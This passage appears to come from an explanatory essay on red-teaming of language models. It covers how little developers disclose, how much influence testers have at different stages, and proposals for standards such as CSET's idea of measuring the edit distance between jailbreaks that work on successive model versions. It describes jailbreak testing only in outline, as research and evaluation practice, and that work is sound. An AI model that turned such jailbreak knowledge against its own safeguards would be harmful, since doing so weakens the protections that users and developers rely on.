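The six cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the 2023 DEF CON event. They found these cases through public reports and news stories. The organisation published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases and released all the attacks in only one. Testers found problems in every case, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The researchers often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what testers found.

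Most of these cases come from the experimental period, so routine use can't have caused the secrecy. The sample is small, and it excludes any campaign that a company kept entirely private. The researchers also looked at public comments that organisations sent to NIST about red-teaming, and concluded that public discussion of it did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution.

They did not conclude that red-teaming was useless. In every case, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

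Since then, developers have reported on their testing more regularly in system cards, but they have rarely published the full set of attacks. A journalist can therefore learn more about each new model, but a researcher who wants to reanalyse the attacks may have less to work with.

Testers may know little about what happened to their work. One told Singh and colleagues that developers had mentioned possible changes to their filters and content policy, but he never found out whether they made any. Non-disclosure agreements can also keep information from the developer. One such agreement was meant to make a company comfortable sharing an unfinished model, but some contracted testers chose not to tell the company about a safety problem because they wanted to remain free to write about it publicly.

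Singh and colleagues warn that a company required to publish everything might run easier tests or fewer of them. Some organisations have taken machines offline before a security test to avoid an embarrassing result. Some details are much less risky to publish. Feffer and colleagues suggest that developers publish the cost of a campaign and name the important risks they knowingly left untested. The list of untested risks would be especially useful to a hospital or school checking whether a developer had tested for the dangers it cares about.

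### Little say over what gets built

A red team brought in after a product is finished can ask for a filter, but it will struggle to question the idea behind the product. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

At the library, the first stage would begin before anyone chose a language model. The red team would ask whether readers needed a chatbot or whether a shelf of staff recommendations would be enough, and what the chatbot must never do. During design, the team would ask what happens if readers trust a bad answer and whether librarians can see when the chatbot fails.

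The proposal would give testers more influence, but it could make their job less clear. Designers, lawyers and managers should already be asking whether a product is a good idea. Testers who help design a system may also become attached to it or pick up the developers' blind spots. The library could deal with this by having one group question the plans and another attack the finished chatbot.

Companies can also treat each launch as an early stage of the next product. An interviewee in Singh and colleagues' study said that red-team findings may lead to further training of a model but rarely justify retraining it from scratch, which costs millions of dollars. Another argued that OpenAI should not begin training GPT-5 until it had appropriately addressed the faults red-teamers found in GPT-4. Routine red-teaming makes such a rule practical because the same company will keep building new versions,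 but the company still has to adopt the rule.

Even a developer that listens may not control how people use its model. One specialist said that she could change a model's training data and objectives but had no control over what customers did with it. She observed that the people who know most about reducing harm often work on the model and lack the power to do it, which belongs to those who run the products. A red team that reports only to the model's developers may therefore reach people who can't fix the problem.

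Public events such as DEF CON give outsiders even less influence, because participants test only finished models. Some participants still valued the experience. One student said a system would become safer as more people got the chance to test it. Another liked the idea of changing who has power over AI but worried that companies were mainly collecting people's data.

Research projects didn't always give testers more power. Anthropic's crowdworkers influenced later models because the company trained on their choices, but they did not decide how it used those choices. None of these studies compares how often testers changed a design before and after red-teaming became routine.

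### Would common standards help?

In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. Participants acknowledged that red-teaming had no agreed best practices. Without them, it is hard to tell whether one system has been red-teamed better than another.

CSET suggests several ways to make comparisons easier, including measuring the *edit distance* between jailbreaks that work on different versions of a model. Edit distance is the number of small changes, such as adding a letter, needed to turn one text into the other. If an old jailbreak works on the new version after a tiny change, the developer may have blocked the wording without fixing the weakness.

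A large edit distance is harder to interpret, because a tester might find a completely different jailbreak in five minutes or try 10,000 one-letter changes before one works. Developers would also need to report the number of attempts and the time spent.

Another suggestion is to release a product to a small group of users before the public launch, so that red-teamers can see how people use it. CSET also raises the possibility of defining the few things a model may do instead of listing everything it may not. That would suit the library's chatbot, which only has to recommend novels, much better than a general-purpose assistant.

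To encourage companies to improve their testing, CSET considers making them liable for harm their models cause. This could make thorough testing cheaper than a lawsuit, but courts would have to put a price on harms that are hard to measure. CSET also suggests that NIST collect and publish good practices.

A standard that tells testers exactly what to try can create the problem it was meant to solve, as the keyword checks in China suggest. Feffer and colleagues offer a more flexible model, a list of questions for organisers to answer. Before a campaign, organisers should state which version they will test, what they fear and how much risk they would accept. Afterwards, they should report what the campaign cost, who will fix the faults and how they will check the repairs.

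A standard based on questions like these would let outsiders compare two campaigns without requiring both teams to run the same attacks. Companies could still give evasive answers, so an outsider would need to check them. But testers would have a place to report faults that nobody had listed in advance.
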